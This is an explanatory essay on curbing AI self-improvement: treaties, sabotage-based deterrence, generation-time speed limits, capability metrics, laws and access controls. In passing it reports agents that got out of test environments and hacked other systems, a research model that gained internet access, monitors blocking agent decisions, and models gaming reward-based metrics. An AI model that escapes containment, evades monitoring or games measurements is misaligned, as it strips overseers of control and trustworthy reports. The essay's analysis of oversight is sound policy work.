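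The drafters admit that a few people working on a very different approach with ordinary computers could escape these measures. They also wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, but that research was already partly automated by late 2026. Inspectors learn less from interviewing a few thousand people when AI agents do much of the work, and agents can work for someone who has never been on an inspector's list.

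The draft's inspection procedure also has a gap, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own data centres. A country must open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's council, but the council acts only by consensus and at first consists of those two countries. The remaining safeguards are each side's intelligence services and, as a last resort, force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. The promise is believable when the target is a small state, but it is much harder to believe that China would accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse.

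The treaty would also give two governments great power over a technology that everyone uses. Its drafters acknowledge that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply for anyone who expects a superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology and would rather build up society's resilience.

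### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and because nobody could verify a treaty. They expect states to restrain one another through fear. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

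Suppose one state makes a dash for superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, every other state is at its mercy. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, and they have the means:

1. They can spy on the developers.
2. They can secretly corrupt the training data or the training run.
3. They can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
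4. They can bomb the data centre.
5. They can threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that expects rivals to sabotage its attempt to build superintelligence should be deterred from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They want states to keep it stable by agreeing which acts would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that no state attacks a site that only runs ordinary services such as chatbots.

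*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because it slows everyone down instead of speeding up one side. But it also argues that sabotage would be unlikely to stop progress permanently and could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

Detection looks like the bigger problem. Nuclear deterrence responds to a launch, which satellites can see. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. A company could begin one in a data centre it already has by giving its agents more permissions, and nothing would look different from outside. They suggest a recursion might make research ten times as fast. A rival that took six months to confirm its suspicions would then be five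 years behind, measured at the old pace, before it did anything. Deterrence also works only between states, so it would not restrain two companies in the same city that are racing each other.

They are more convincing about why states might race anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who fear a rival's superintelligence might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own, and even 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Sabotage might restrain such officials, but a treaty with inspections would also give them evidence that the rival had stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would keep the threat of force too.

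### Speed limits and the problem of measuring speed

Ord lists restrictions short of a general ban: careful monitoring of self-improvement, keeping people in meaningful control of it, a limit on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular methods. Legislators could impose them, or companies could adopt them together or alone. He also suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

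These measures act on the feedback loop. By Ord's theorem, a legal minimum for the generation time would prevent capability from growing towards infinity at a finite date, but growth could still be fast. If a company could introduce a new generation only every six months, but each was ten times as capable as the last, capability would still rise a hundredfold in a year. To slow growth, the law would also have to limit how much capability could increase with each generation.

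The effect of a limit on how fast AI improves can depend on how improvement is measured. For example, a rule might let a chess program improve by 5% a month. If the rule applies to the Elo rating, a program rated 2,000 may gain 100 points, which improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 78%. If it applies to the odds, the program may gain only about eight points. Measurements alone can't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, so regulators would have to act without proof.

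In late 2026 two leading companies were arguing about what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. He wanted the industry to adopt the measure as a shared speed limit to guard against unmonitored self-improvement. Unlike a count of operations, pre-training loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

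Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data but said that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
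|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expected developers to game the measure once rules depended on it, perhaps by relying even more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. He still thinks the measure is useful as one among several.

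Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. In 2024, when American and European regulators were adopting them, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them, arguing that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computing power. It recommended using a threshold only to choose which models to test. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues cited a correlation of over 95% between computing power and benchmark performance. But such a correlation can come largely from the difference between tiny and huge models, so computing power may not rank the leading models correctly.

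Kaplan's figures suggest that the number of operations used to train a model is no longer a good guide to how dangerous it is. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. California's law, as enacted, counts a model as a "frontier model" only above 10²⁶, so it misses most of a leading company's models from that year. Counting operations is still a reasonable way to find large projects, which is what a treaty inspector needs.

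Kaplan instead wants companies to test capability after all training is finished, test whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and let outside auditors work inside the company. He also suggests holding back a new model from internal use for a period before the company uses it to develop a successor. This would directly lengthen the generation time, so it would slow the loop more than any of the other ideas. But a company would lose its lead if rivals didn't do the same, and without auditors on site nobody outside could tell whether it was complying.

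Some reporting already happens voluntarily. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published in September. One is the share of its research that Claude leads. Another comes from monitoring more than 30,000 agents working at the same time. The monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 of over a billion decisions. The third is the share of research computing power that went to safety work, which was 6% in one week of July. These measures are close to the monitoring that Ord has in mind, though none of them is a generation time, and Anthropic chose what to measure and when.

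A company that sets its own limit also decides whether it has reached that limit. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. After METR published its findings on the company's progress, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz).

### Pauses, laws and diplomacy

OpenAI has paused model training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI remained among the leading developers after both pauses, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the pauses were responses to containment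 failures rather than limits on how fast its models improve one another, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

Governments have mostly required disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares three American state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one of them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026) covers the EU's powers.

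| Law | In effect from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
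| EU, AI Act | 2 August 2026 (enforcement powers) | The European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws limits self-improvement. The state laws make companies write down their plans and report accidents, which would help the public learn of a dangerous self-improvement loop but would not slow it. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so its largest fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue. Better algorithms don't weaken a revenue test as they do a computing threshold, but a revenue test misses a secret project that sells nothing.

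The EU can do much more to a company, but its strongest power is over access to the market, and laboratories use their newest models internally before selling them. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which may soon test how far the law reaches. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, a company could run a self-improvement loop indefinitely without answering to the EU, as long as it didn't release the results.

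Britain's proposal comes closest to addressing the problem. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Any such agreement needs the United States and China, and both are in the G20. But the compact has no agreed text or method of verification yet, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

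Some heads of AI companies now call for restraint too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which lists five elements he thinks any effective law should contain at a minimum. He also describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because rivals have to match them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race too.

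Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence strategy, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and to take "meaningfully different actions" from its present course. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang promised no slowdown at Meta and asked for no government intervention. Fithian proposed instead to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate an agreement with China.

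These statements weaken one part of Vinge's argument. He assumed that competitors would always want the next advance more than they feared it, but several now say publicly that a common limit would be better for everyone. They have agreed to set standards together in the White House Accords, which OpenAI cites in support of its proposal. However, none has yet accepted a limit that would bind it while a rival kept going.

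### Limiting what AI can reach

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, thinks that most of these proposals aim at the wrong thing. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, breaks down an AI system's effect on the world into three parts, using scores between 0 and 1 for its intelligence (I), its knowledge (K) and its control (C), meaning the actions it is able and allowed to take:

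competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

Competence is the sum of what the system achieves by working things out, what it achieves by following known recipes, and what it can do through access alone. For a superintelligence with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1, competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving its intelligence (I) lowers the total to 0.175, while halving its control (C) lowers it to 0.1. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and what secrets they can read. Governments would audit the access of AI systems connected to infrastructure, and no single person or program could authorise a critical action.

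The answer is largely built into the formula, because control is a factor in every term and intelligence in only one. Luuk also tested the idea with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. A more intelligent agent picks promising ideas more often, but every agent needs the same time to test an idea. In a digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast.

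The same delay slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a task takes a person 30 days and an AI system one day. If both then have to wait nine days for approval, the person needs 39 days and the AI system ten, so the AI system's speed advantage falls from 30 times to about four. Luuk's simulation assumes that intelligence never makes tests quicker, though clever researchers often find quicker tests.

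The argument is strong where discoveries depend on physical experiments. In the simulation, even a perfect agent needed almost a hundred times as long when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is the main exception, and AI research is mostly digital. A system that improves its own software can test thousands of ideas in parallel without waiting for a laboratory or a factory.

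His remedy still applies if people put the delay there deliberately. A rule that no model may start training its successor without approval from people outside the project would restrict control rather than intelligence, and it would need no agreed measure of capability. Inspectors would need access to the company to enforce it, as they would for Kaplan's delay. Luuk acknowledges that companies have commercial reasons to remove steps that slow them down, and his simulation contains no competing developers. A laboratory that waited nine days for each approval would face the pressure that Vinge described in 1993 if its rival did not have to wait.
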